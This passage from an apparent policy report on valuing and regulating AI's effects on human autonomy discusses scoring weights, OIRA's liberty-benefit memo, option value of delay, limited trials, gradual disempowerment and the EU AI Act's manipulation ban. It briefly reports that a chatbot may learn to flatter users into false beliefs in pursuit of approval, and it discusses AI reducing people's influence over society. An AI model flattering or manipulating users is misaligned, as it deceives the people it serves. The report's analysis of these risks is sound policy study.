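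Participants should compare the changes in productivity and autonomy between no rule and a ban, rather than judge how important each is in general. In the example, human review loses 40 points on productivity. If those points represent its £400 million cost, the full range from no rule to a ban is £1 billion a year. Participants then compare that £1 billion with the difference in workers' autonomy over the same range. They give 100 to whichever difference matters more and rate the other in proportion. If they give the £1 billion 100 and the difference in autonomy 80, then w, the weight on autonomy, is 80/180, or 0.44, and human review scores highest. If they give autonomy 50, w is 50/150, or 0.33, and the department should do nothing.

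Ignoring the range can reverse a result. Say the participants settle on a weight of 0.45, at which human review beats no rule by 64.5 to 55. Ministers then drop the ban from the list. Human review is now the best remaining option for autonomy and the worst for productivity, so its scores become 100 and 0, and those for no rule become 0 and 100. If the participants keep their 0.45, human review loses by 45 to 55, though nothing about either option has changed. They should have adjusted the weight, because the range for autonomy has shrunk to 70% of its former size and the range for productivity to 40%:

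(0.45 × 0.7) / (0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.59

With that weight human review wins again.

Scoring doesn't let a regulator avoid pricing autonomy, because once the productivity range is in pounds, anyone can turn a weight into a price. At w = 0.36, a point of autonomy is worth about £5.7 million, and the 70 points that human review provides are worth £400 million, or £40 per worker, which restates the breakeven value from the previous section. At w = 0.67, a point is worth £20 million and human review is worth £140 per worker. Scoring does let people reach a price by comparing whole situations, which some may find easier than answering a survey about pennies an hour. It also includes the ban, which a breakeven calculation for a single rule leaves out.

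### Who sets the weights

In many official exercises, the government that wants the policy also sets the weights. The Scottish Government's *LHEES*, its guidance on local heat and energy efficiency strategies, gives carbon emissions and fuel poverty a weight of 0.3 each and five other criteria, including financial and social effects, 0.08 each. Its analysts agreed these weights with the government. Publishing them helps, because anyone can see that the financial criterion counts for about a quarter as much as carbon. But the weights are meant to reflect the "relative importance" of the criteria, an approach the British guide warns against. A trivial difference in carbon between two heating plans could be stretched to fill the scale and decide which plan ranks higher.

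How officials divide the criteria also affects the result. The five smaller Scottish criteria have a combined weight of 0.4, more than carbon or fuel poverty alone. An official who split autonomy into authenticity, agency and competence and gave each a weight of 0.2 would give autonomy 0.6 in total, perhaps without intending to.

Ministers have the best claim to set the weights, because voters can vote them out. But ministers also have a motive to choose weights that produce the answer they want, and small changes can alter the result. In the British guide's own illustration, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% and trimming two others changes the winner from option A to option C, by 83 points to 82.5. An earlier table in the guide gives option C 40 points on the first criterion, while later tables give it 80. If the score were 40, option A would stay ahead under both sets of weights.

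Experts are better placed to give scores than weights. A specialist in scheduling software can judge how much discretion a ban would restore to warehouse staff, but she has no special authority on how much output the country should give up for it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* similarly argues that randomly chosen citizens are well suited to deliberating about collective purposes and acceptable levels of risk, but not to working out quickly why a system failed.

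Several such groups have already discussed AI. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) describes 60 randomly selected people who met over three weekends during Belgium's EU presidency and produced nine key messages. A Swiss assembly, described in a report published by the EPFL AI Center, met for four full days and made proposals to the political authorities. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman) studies juries in which non-experts work through trade-offs between values in AI. The Belgian and Swiss groups produced messages and proposals rather than weights, but a panel that can write key messages in three weekends could probably compare £1 billion with a described change in working life.

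Publishing only the panel's average would be a mistake. Imagine that 20 of 60 members choose a weight below 0.36, 25 choose one between 0.36 and 0.67, and 15 choose a higher one. Only the 25 in the middle group rank human review first, but 40 members prefer it to no rule and 45 prefer it to a ban. Those majorities are more useful to a minister than a mean of 0.47 or 0.52.

### Liberty as a benefit of deregulation

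On 21 October 2025 the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews American regulations for the White House, issued memorandum M-25-36. It encourages agencies to count two effects when they repeal rules, and to describe them in words where they have no figures. The first is "Private-Conduct Liberty Benefits". OIRA wrote that "deregulation increases the scope of private freedom" and leaves individuals and firms free to pursue interests they define for themselves. The second is "Aggregated Impacts", the idea that several repeals together may be worth more than the sum of their separate effects. OIRA's example is energy deregulation, which it expects to make driving and household electricity cheaper and also to help AI companies, whose innovations would then benefit consumers.

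OIRA reasons that figures for marginal economic effects may not fully capture the return of free choice in a market. Agencies should still quantify gains in freedom whenever they can, and OIRA cites *Michigan v. EPA* in warning them not to rely on words alone when numbers are possible. For instance, a rule on pesticide disposal needs figures, but a rule on the American flag on wine labels may not. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda* describes the drafters as having "split opinions" on the value of cost-benefit analysis.

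Stuart Shapiro, a public policy scholar who worked at OIRA from 1998 to 2003, is harsher in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. He expects good analysis to often show that a repeal is costly, and he thinks the memorandum in effect requires OIRA to ignore this when the president wants the repeal. The memorandum also cuts the time for reviewing a repeal from 90 days to 28, or 14 if the agency considers the old rule plainly unlawful. Shapiro concedes that earlier presidents also overrode inconvenient analyses, but he says they tried to respect the norm that analysis improves regulation. He now sees little reason for a future pro-regulation president to ask for detailed analysis either. He describes the new benefits as ones that agencies need not quantify, which makes the memorandum sound more permissive than it is. Still, an agency with 28 days and a favoured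 result has little incentive to quantify them.

Stawasz, in *OIRA’s Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis*, objects that agencies would be counting the same benefit twice. Suppose a safety rule removes a £300 heater from the shops, and a buyer would have paid up to £350 for it. She loses £50 of consumer surplus, the difference between the most she would pay and the price. Repealing the rule gives her the £50 back. If the agency then records her freedom to buy the heater as a further benefit, it has counted the £50 twice. Stawasz adds that agencies normally counted such losses as costs when they made the rule. If repeal created a benefit beyond reversing those costs, a government could generate it at will by passing rules and then repealing them.

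He is right about most of what people mean by freedom of choice in a shop. He may be missing a small part, because an estimate based on heater sales could easily leave out the kind of premium that people paid to choose in the lottery experiments. But some people in those experiments paid to avoid choosing, so an agency would need evidence about the particular market before counting an extra choice as a benefit.

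### The same test for losses to AI

OIRA describes liberty as the freedom to pursue one's "self-defined interests", which is close to the definition of autonomy used for the example rule. A shop assistant who cannot get anyone to change her Saturday shift is less able to pursue her interests. If officials may count this kind of freedom without putting a number on it when repealing a rule increases it, they need a reason not to do the same when an AI system reduces it.

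One possible reason is that governments, unlike employers, coerce people. The shop assistant agreed to the job and can leave it, and the employer who installs scheduling software is exercising its own freedom. This will satisfy someone who cares only about freedom from the state. But OIRA's stated rationale concerns what economic figures fail to capture, and they can fail to capture a worker's loss of control just as they can a firm's. Stawasz similarly points out that the memorandum leaves out the liberty of people who breathe dirty air or work in unnecessarily dangerous conditions.

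Jason Marisam foresaw the problem in *Virtue Analysis* (2014), a reply to Sunstein. He noted that agencies had so far treated dignity only as a benefit of regulation, and warned that conservatives would reject a method that could only help the case for rules. M-25-36 has the opposite bias. Marisam considers two ways to handle a rule that promotes one value and harms another. Officials could assess both values, but they might adjust two vague quantities until they get the result they want. Or they could presume that the values cancel out. For the example rule, cancelling would remove both the employers' freedom and the workers' control and leave only a cost of £400 million, so the decision would still depend on the priced effects.

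A better way to treat the two sides equally is to apply Stawasz's objection about double counting. For each freedom that someone claims, the analyst checks whether the assessment already includes it in an item with a monetary value.

| Freedom affected by the example rule | Already priced? |
|---|---|
| Employers' freedom to schedule as they like | Mostly, within the £400 million |
| Workers' chance of a better shift | Yes, £2.5 million |
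| Workers' control over their shifts | No |
| Quick approval of shift swaps | Only if the analyst adds the £20 million cost of delay |

On this test, the workers' control deserves a separate entry. Most of the employers' freedom does not, but only because the assessment has already counted what employers lose. A shopkeeper who simply dislikes the state telling her how to treat her staff has a complaint that the £400 million may not include, so she is entitled to an entry too.

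The objection can also apply to autonomy lost to AI. Suppose workers will accept jobs with no right of appeal only if they are paid an extra £30 a year. Part of the loss is then already in the wage bill. If the rule lets employers stop paying the £30, an analyst who counts both the employers' saving and the full value of the workers' regained control counts £30 per worker twice. Similarly, if someone pays for an AI assistant because it lets her run her own small business, the amount she is willing to pay already includes that benefit.

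Market prices can reflect a loss of autonomy only if people foresee it and can act on it. The extra £30 will not appear if workers don't know that software sets their shifts, or if every warehouse in town uses the same product. A person who will lose a skill over five years does not deduct that loss from what she pays for a chatbot today. If the chatbot has shaped her opinions, it may also have shaped what she would pay for it. The double-counting objection is therefore strong when people make informed choices between products, but weak for the gradual losses that assessments are most likely to omit.

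"Aggregated Impacts" would also apply to both benefits and harms. If several repeals can have a combined value greater than the sum of their individual values, the 20 scheduling tools in the warehouse can together do more harm than the sum of their individual harms. Each claim needs evidence of how the parts interact. The UK government accepts that projects can be worth more as a group than separately when together they transform something, but it requires officials to explain that assumption and support it with evidence. OIRA's memorandum has no comparable requirement.

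### How words fare against numbers

British guidance has long told officials to take account of effects that have no price. Yet after its 2025 review, HM Treasury set out to fix a "continued over-emphasis" on benefit-cost ratios, which divide priced benefits by priced costs, and promised to make clear that it does not endorse minimum ratios. The Treasury runs the system and has no obvious reason to invent the problem, but its diagnosis does not show how often officials let a ratio override a well-described effect.

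Bayefsky expects a similar imbalance if officials price some benefits to dignity and describe others only in words. She thinks regulators and the public will take the priced ones more seriously, whether or not they matter more. In the example rule, better shifts have a price of 25p per worker and control over shifts has none, so a hurried reader may take 25p to be what the rule is worth to workers.

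Counting losses of autonomy instead of describing them may help less than hoped. Chen (2018), in *What's in a Number*, argues that cost-benefit analysis essentially means monetising effects and adding them up, and that the usual contrast between quantitative and qualitative methods is misleading. Without a monetary value, a count of the decisions that managers change would therefore be left out of the total, just as a written description would.

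In an opinion piece summarised in the Center for Progressive Reform's *In New Articles, Member Scholars Highlight Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sinden argues that cost-benefit analysis has a chilling effect on public protections because EPA staff are afraid to propose some rules. If she is right, counting weak entries in published assessments would understate the problem, since rules that staff were afraid to propose have no assessments. However, the center campaigns for stronger regulation, and an opinion piece is weak evidence of what officials fear.

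Once qualitative arguments count in a decision, officials can shape them to fit the outcome they want, as the EPA's reversals on mercury suggest. Marisam imagines a government that favours regulation citing "magnanimity" to support a rule that hurts a few people and helps many, while its opponents cite "temperance" to block one. *Whither Rationality?*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, finds that progressive and Republican sceptics of cost-benefit analysis both talk about values instead of doing analysis.

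Marisam suggests that OIRA could draw up a list of values that agencies may count, or accept and reject values case by case until a practice emerges. A list would stop agencies from inventing values, but autonomy would surely be on it, and each government could still change how much autonomy matters. Swing weights make such changes easier to spot, provided officials fix the weights before they see the totals and use the same scale each time. If one government adopts the right to human review with a weight of 0.5 on autonomy and the next repeals it with a weight of 0.3, workers can ask what changed to justify giving less weight to their control over their shifts.

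## Precaution: when to wait, and when to allow and watch

Often nobody knows how AI will affect people, yet a panel that scores a rule for autonomy assumes it has a rough idea. A system may prove harmless or cause a loss that no later rule can repair, and the evidence may take years to arrive. Officials therefore have to decide when to act as well as what to do.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

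The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting before the evidence of harm is complete. Under a weak version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. This rules out only one reason for inaction, so a department could still reject the example rule because £400 million is too much, but not merely because no study had yet proved a lasting loss of control.

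The moderate version treats credible evidence of harm as a positive reason to act. The European Commission set it out officially in its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle. The Commission would invoke the principle when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot settle how large the risk is. Officials should keep any measure proportionate, treat similar cases alike, and weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. They should also review the measure as evidence arrives and make clear who has to produce that evidence. The Commission does not aim for zero risk, and it regards the acceptable level of risk as a political choice. It was writing about health and the environment, so a regulator who applies the principle to autonomy is extending it.

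Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 held that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Under such a rule, before switching on scheduling software, an employer would have to show that it does no lasting harm to workers' control.

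Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course, including doing nothing. It would ban the scheduling software because the software might erode workers' control, but it would also forbid that ban, which might eliminate jobs and would end the nurse's midnight shift swaps. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

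Defenders have replied by stating more exactly when the principle applies. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires consistency, meaning that a version that justifies a measure must not also prohibit it. Suppose the version in use allows action against "credible threats of a lasting loss to millions of people". The software might meet that description, but the example rule probably does not, because its costs are mostly money and a government can repeal it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would reserve the most cautious response for cases where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about the gains they would give up. His conditions would not cover the example rule, because losing a say over shifts is not a catastrophe and £400 million a year matters to people.

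These replies save the precautionary principle by narrowing it, but it then depends heavily on how regulators define words such as "credible" and "lasting". Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, think that policymakers should err on the side of caution with AI because the harm could be near-existential. That reasoning does not easily apply to AI that sets staff rotas. They also recommend treating AI regulation as an investment that officials can delay, expand, revise or abandon as they learn, an idea economists have developed in some detail.

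### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on a natural area. They showed that an analyst who replaces an uncertain future with its average will approve such projects too readily. Because nobody can restore the land after building on it, waiting has an option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open while information about an irreversible harm is still arriving.

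A small example shows how this works. Using an AI system yields £100 million in each of two periods. There is a 0.4 probability that it also causes an irreversible loss of £400 million in the second period. The regulator can allow it now or wait one period, and the example ignores discounting. In millions of pounds, allowing it now is worth

100 + 100 − 0.4 × 400 = 40

An analyst who compares this only with a permanent ban, worth zero, will allow the system. But suppose research during the first period will reveal whether the system is harmful. The regulator who waits gives up the first £100 million, then allows the system if it is safe and bans it if it is not:

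0 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

Waiting is now better by £20 million. But if only deployment can reveal the harm, a regulator who waits learns nothing by the second period. Allowing the system then would be worth 100 − 0.4 × 400 = −60 (in £ million), so the regulator bans it, and waiting is worth zero. The option value is the difference between the value of waiting with new information and without it, which is £60 million.

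Now suppose the harm is reversible, in the sense that one period of use reveals it and the regulator can withdraw the system before the £400 million loss occurs. Allowing the system immediately is worth

100 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 160

| Situation | Allow now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible; research reveals the truth | 40 | 60 |
| Irreversible; only deployment reveals it | 40 | 0 |
| Reversible; research or deployment reveals it | 160 | 60 |

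Waiting is better only in the first row, although the probability and size of the harm are the same in all three. Even in that row, it is better only if the harm is more than one-third likely, and if the harm is more than one-half likely, even an analyst who ignores option value would refuse. If the research has a probability q of revealing the truth and otherwise teaches nothing, waiting is worth 60q, which exceeds 40 only when q is above two-thirds. "More research is needed" is therefore a weak argument for delay unless someone can say which study would settle the question and when its results would be available.

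Option value can also count against regulation. If employers must spend £1 billion on new review systems to comply with a rule, they will not get the money back if the rule is later repealed. An official who is unsure whether the rule is needed has a reason to start with a cheaper version.

### Learning from use or from the laboratory

Economists who study AI disagree about how fast it should be adopted, partly because they make different assumptions about how regulators learn. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares "learning by doing", where harms can be discovered only through real use, with "lab learning", where researchers can discover them without any adoption. For learning by doing, Gans assumes that the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so full adoption reveals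 any harm within one period.

If b is the benefit per period, d the damage per period, μ the probability that the AI is harmful and δ the weight on the second period, then allowing full, reversible adoption is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The last term is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears. Suppose b is 100, d is 200, μ is 0.6 and δ is 1. The regulator expects to lose 20 in the first period and gain 40 in the second, so allowing the AI is worth 20, even though harm is more likely than not. The next table compares the best rate of early adoption with the rate a regulator would choose if it could learn nothing. An optimist here expects benefits to exceed damage.

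| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use reveals harm | Faster | Slower for an optimist; may be faster for a pessimist |
| Laboratory reveals harm | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Laboratory tests work best when people behave as they would outside the laboratory. Gans points out that such tests may find an AI system's direct effects but miss those that emerge as everyone adjusts to it. In education, AI may weaken students' motivation by making their work harder to assess, but over a longer period it opens new ways to learn. A workplace laboratory could likewise show whether people understand a rota, but not whether managers still think it is their job to change one five years later.

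Gans's case for rapid adoption is weaker when harm is gradual. In the model, a period of full adoption without visible damage proves that the AI is safe. But if a skill takes ten years to fade, the first two years would also show no visible damage. The regulator would therefore learn little from rapid adoption, and the harm might be much harder to reverse by the time it appeared.

### Permission after a limited trial

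Regulators can allow a limited release instead of choosing between full release and a ban. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that the regulator allow full release if the risk looks small enough. Otherwise, they recommend that the regulator let the developer supply the AI only to a limited number of users, then use the results to approve or withdraw it.

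In their model, the regulator has a reason to set these limits directly instead of taxing harm. Developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each one is. A developer who is sure that no harm will occur expects to pay no damages, so even the threat of large damages has no effect, but a cap on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

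The right size for the trial depends on how much a small group can reveal. Guerreiro and colleagues set the chance that a trial produces information at (m/k)^α, where m is the number of users, k is the number that guarantees information, and α is below 1. If k is a million and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of producing information and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance.

In the earlier example, suppose a tenth of users have the AI in the first period, and that this is enough to reveal whether it is harmful. If it is, only those users are stuck with it. The trial is worth 100 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (100 − 400) × 0.1 = 58, almost as much as waiting for research and well above the 40 from immediate release. But if the trial has only a 10% chance of detecting the harm, as Gans's assumption implies, a clean result would lower the probability of harm only from 40% to 37.5%.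 The regulator would still refuse wider release, and the trial would be worth 4.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the regulator can reverse the first release. If it cannot, they advise simply allowing an AI system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbidding the rest. This rule seems too strict when the harm is irreversible only for participants, because the trial still protects everyone else, as the figure of 58 shows.

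The model suits autonomy well in two ways. First, it recognizes that short-run effects can differ from long-run ones, so some uncertainty remains even after a successful trial, and the regulator may withdraw a product because of it. Second, it allows for users who ignore harm to themselves, such as Guerreiro and colleagues' example of people who like a chatbot because it saves effort and overlook what repeated reliance does to their memory and autonomy. Such users will pay full price, so the developer has even less reason to hold back. A trial that measured only their satisfaction would miss the harm.

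### The case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches the most cautious result of the three. In its model, a technology makes the economy grow faster but may lead to a disaster, after which some industries cannot stop using it. The model assumes that regulators learn as time passes, regardless of how many industries have adopted the technology. Early adoption therefore adds to the possible damage without helping regulators learn, so adoption should be gradual and start in the least dangerous industries.

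In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Damage in an affected industry is one to five times what the industry produces, and half the industries using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. They give two reasons why faster growth justifies slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when future output is growing quickly, a short delay gives up little by comparison. The result reverses if the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output.

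Firms have already moved much faster than this, since 69% of those in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use AI. Acemoglu and Lensman would expect this, because firms do not bear all the damage they may cause. They show that regulators can help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. By analogy, a regulator might let firms use AI freely to schedule lorries but set limits on using it to schedule people.

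In the model, years without a disaster also lower the probability of one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. This is reasonable for a disaster that everyone would recognise. But with a gradual loss of autonomy, people could lose the ability the regulator is worried about during those 20 years without anyone recognising it.

### Which losses of autonomy can be undone

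Some losses of autonomy are easy to reverse. If scheduling software assigns shifts automatically unless a worker objects, the employer can change the setting overnight so that it proposes shifts and waits for the worker to answer. The regulator has little reason to delay such a system and can allow it while monitoring the result. A worker who has not chosen a shift for five years may still need to be reminded that she can.

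Skills usually take longer to restore. The Norwegian doctors detected as many polyps after giving up AI as before they had it, which suggests that experienced people may lose little. People also tend to relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. A skill is harder to restore when new recruits never learn it. An employer might have 100 supervisors who can draw up a fair rota by hand. If 10% of those remaining leave each year and their replacements rely on software, 59 of the original group will be left after five years, 35 after ten and 12 after twenty. The employer can restore the skill while some of them are still there to teach it, but the cost rises every year.

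Institutions may be the hardest to restore. Suppose a benefits office stops employing people to hear appeals. It can hire new ones later, but by then the forms, deadlines and case files may be designed for the software, and nobody may remember how to judge a difficult claim. Rebuilding the appeals process would be slow and expensive, but still possible. Australia ended its automated benefit-debt scheme, Robodebt, after a few years and agreed to repay hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme used simple calculations rather than AI, and it ended because courts, campaigners and voters could still put pressure on the government. A loss becomes irreversible when the people who would want to undo it can no longer exert that pressure.

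Regulators can sometimes make a loss easier to reverse. In the two-period example, this raises the value of allowing the system from £40 million to £160 million. It would be worth paying up to £120 million for this if only deployment reveals the harm, and up to £100 million if the alternative was waiting for research. An employer could keep a few teams that schedule by hand, or have supervisors take over from the software for one week a year. The example rule has a similar effect, because managers who regularly reconsider shifts keep the authority and practice they would need if the software had to be removed. Part of the £400 million therefore pays for keeping the option to remove the software, a benefit that none of the earlier estimates of workers' own preferences would fully include.

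### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the best-known argument that AI could cause an irreversible loss of human influence without any sudden disaster. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and cooperation. The second reason is easy to miss because it has always applied. For example, governments educate citizens whose taxes they depend on, and they cannot mistreat everyone when they need people to staff the police and the army.

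If AI takes over most of this work, that dependence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because firms and governments that keep people in charge fall behind competitors that do not. Economic, political and cultural systems also affect one another, since companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion. Using one system to correct another may only move the problem. For example, if the state supports people who no longer earn wages, they come to rely on it just as it stops needing them.

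A cost-benefit analysis would record the growth in output from AI but might miss a loss of autonomy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" form of disempowerment in which output grows quickly and people remain well off while their share of economic decisions shrinks. They also expect people to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, so some of the loss could occur before AI can do the work.

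Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People notice what is happening to them, disagree about it and organise. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Institutions also differ between Europe, China and the United States, so he expects paths to diverge and sometimes reverse. But he acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make protest less effective, so Jedlička's evidence is strongest for the years before governments have such tools.

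Another objection is that people will keep their formal powers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents, regards the remedy as political because humans can still vote and regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) doubts that this would be enough, arguing that laws protect people only while the AI's dependence on people and what it would lose in a conflict are, combined, large enough. That argument concerns AI with its own aims and far greater abilities than ours, so it has little bearing on a program that draws up staff rotas.

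Handing decisions to AI is not always a loss. The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that AI which reliably does what people want could make better decisions than selfish or incompetent humans and increase people's effective control. It also raises the question of whether society could deal with problems of disempowerment as they emerge. The answer depends on whether people would still have the means to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) provides a useful test. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough.

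Nobody has a reliable probability for this outcome, and it would be unreasonable to attribute all of the risk to one scheduling tool. But a regulator can still ask whether each system removes a way for people to change course later, such as an appeal, a strike or a trained official who can refuse. If it does, the case for waiting is stronger than the immediate loss to users would suggest.

### How long a trial has to be

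Trials of AI often last weeks or months, and a gradual harm may be too small to detect in that time. Suppose 60% of workers can get an unsuitable shift changed, and a new scheduling tool lowers that share by one percentage point a year. After six months the loss is half a point. Researchers would need about 150,000 workers with the tool and as many without it to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that loss. After three years the loss is three points, and about 4,200 workers in each group would be enough. If the loss does not begin until the third year, a six-month trial of any size will miss it.

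The longer trial costs more in lost productivity. Suppose the tool would add £250 million a year to output, or £25 for each of 10 million workers. A six-month delay would cost £125 million, and a three-year delay would cost £750 million, or £707 million in present value at a 3% discount rate.

The comparison needs only 4,200 workers without the tool, and keeping them off it for three years costs about £315,000. The regulator could let everyone else have the tool and learn just as much. The rest of the £707 million pays for protection, because if the harm proves irreversible, only the trial group will have suffered it. If the harm is reversible, the regulator can save nearly all of the £707 million by allowing the tool and watching both groups.

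Whether delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible harm. If the tool has a 60% chance of being harmless, the expected cost of needless delay is 0.6 × £707 million, or £424 million. The regulator has a 32% chance of preventing the harm (a 40% chance that it exists times an 80% chance that the trial detects it). Delay is therefore worthwhile if the harm, after subtracting the extra output, is at least £424 million ÷ 0.32, about £1.3 billion or £133 per worker. This total covers all future years, so a permanent loss could reach it quite easily.

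Long trials have practical problems that these figures don't include. Workers in the same warehouse resemble one another, so researchers need more of them. Some of METR's programmers would not do certain tasks without AI, and workers in a comparison group might be just as reluctant to go without it for three years. The software will also have changed several times by then, which is a reason to test a lasting feature, such as whether a manager can override the rota, rather than a particular version.

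A trial with scattered workers may also miss what happens when every employer adopts the tool. As long as most warehouses still have human supervisors, a worker who dislikes the software can find another job, and her employer has a reason to listen to her. To study the wider effect, the regulator would have to keep the tool out of a whole region. With a million workers, that would cost about £75 million over three years before discounting. Even a regional trial can't measure effects on a national government. The nearest substitute is to compare countries that adopt AI at different speeds, though they will also differ in many other ways.

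## Legal limits that productivity gains cannot outweigh

Most of the methods described so far would let a large enough productivity gain justify almost any loss of autonomy. If a scheduling tool added £25 billion a year to output, none of the estimates between £3 and £210 per worker would outweigh that gain. A legal limit is a prohibition or guaranteed right that applies whatever the size of the economic gain. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps" because a person who holds one can refuse a measure that would make society as a whole better off. Similarly, an employer cannot justify locking the fire exits by showing that doing so raised output.

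Lawmakers still have to define what a limit protects. The definition matters as much as a price does in cost-benefit analysis, because the limit does not cover losses that the definition leaves out.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act bans a short list of practices, including the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". Another ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

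Manipulation can fall under the ban even if nobody intends it. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. A chatbot that flatters users into false beliefs because they reward it with a thumbs up could therefore fall under the ban. The ban does not apply if the behaviour is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions.

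The AI Act does not define significant harm. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, mentions important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests, and includes harms that accumulate over time. The Commission adds that psychological harm may build up before anyone notices it. It advises authorities to consider cumulative effects, the number of people affected, and whether the harm is lasting or reversible. It drew these factors by analogy from other EU law, citing two judgments on protected habitats.

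The ban looks better suited to gradual harm than to diffuse harm, because the Commission also writes that "individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". A large number of victims can make a serious harm worse, but apparently it cannot make trivial harms significant. Suppose one chatbot does £30 of harm to each of 10 million users and another does £20,000 of harm to each of 1,000. The ban would probably reach only the second, although the first does 15 times as much harm in total (£300 million against £20 million). Many people would defend that result, since ruining a few lives seems worse than slightly inconveniencing a great many, but a different rule would be needed to address the first chatbot's harm.

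The ban is harder to apply to harm that builds up across products than to harm that builds up over time. Authorities must establish a plausible causal link between a system's technique and the harm. They might manage this for a single chatbot that a person has used for five years, but hardly for 20 tools from different companies that each had a small effect.

Losing autonomy is also not enough by itself for the ban to apply. The European Commission says the ban is meant partly to protect autonomy, but the main harms it lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The person who left a planning dispute with an opinion they never examined may have lost some authenticity without suffering any of these harms.

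Officials can also consider benefits when they judge whether a harm is significant. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It considers the chatbot unlikely to cause significant harm, partly because the long-term benefits to users' health outweigh their temporary discomfort. This comparison is much narrower than one between users' health and a company's revenue, because the benefits and the discomfort both fall on the users.

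The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the threshold for these bans high and in parts highly subjective. The Commission reads the bans narrowly because violating them interferes most with other people's freedom and brings the largest fines. EU consumer law does not require significant harm. A misleading practice can break that law just because it is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase, but the law covers only dealings between businesses and consumers.

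### Evidence for a new ban

The European Commission must review the list of bans every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), drew on 547 consultation responses, slightly more than a tenth of which proposed further bans. Several respondents raised addictive design and "dark patterns", interfaces that steer people into choices they did not mean to make, and others raised AI companions. The Commission thinks the existing bans already cover the most harmful cases, and it will monitor the rest.

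For evidence of actual harm, the Commission relied mainly on an OECD database, compiled largely from news reports, that listed 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025. The Commission acknowledges that such databases are incomplete. They are also likely to miss gradual harm, because newspapers report frauds and suicides but not a skill that fades over six years. Nobody would have reported the 17-point gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz as an incident either. When one government raised concerns about AI for independent learning, the Commission replied that evidence of a high risk was limited and that it had found no incidents.

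Lawmakers acted faster on a harm with identifiable victims. In 2026 they banned AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

### Human oversight and rights assessments

The AI Act permits "high-risk" systems if they meet certain conditions. In the workplace, high-risk systems include those that recruit staff, affect the terms of a job, or assign tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. A program that gives the best Saturday shifts to the most punctual staff would probably count as high-risk, but one that only matches workers' stated availability to expected sales might not.

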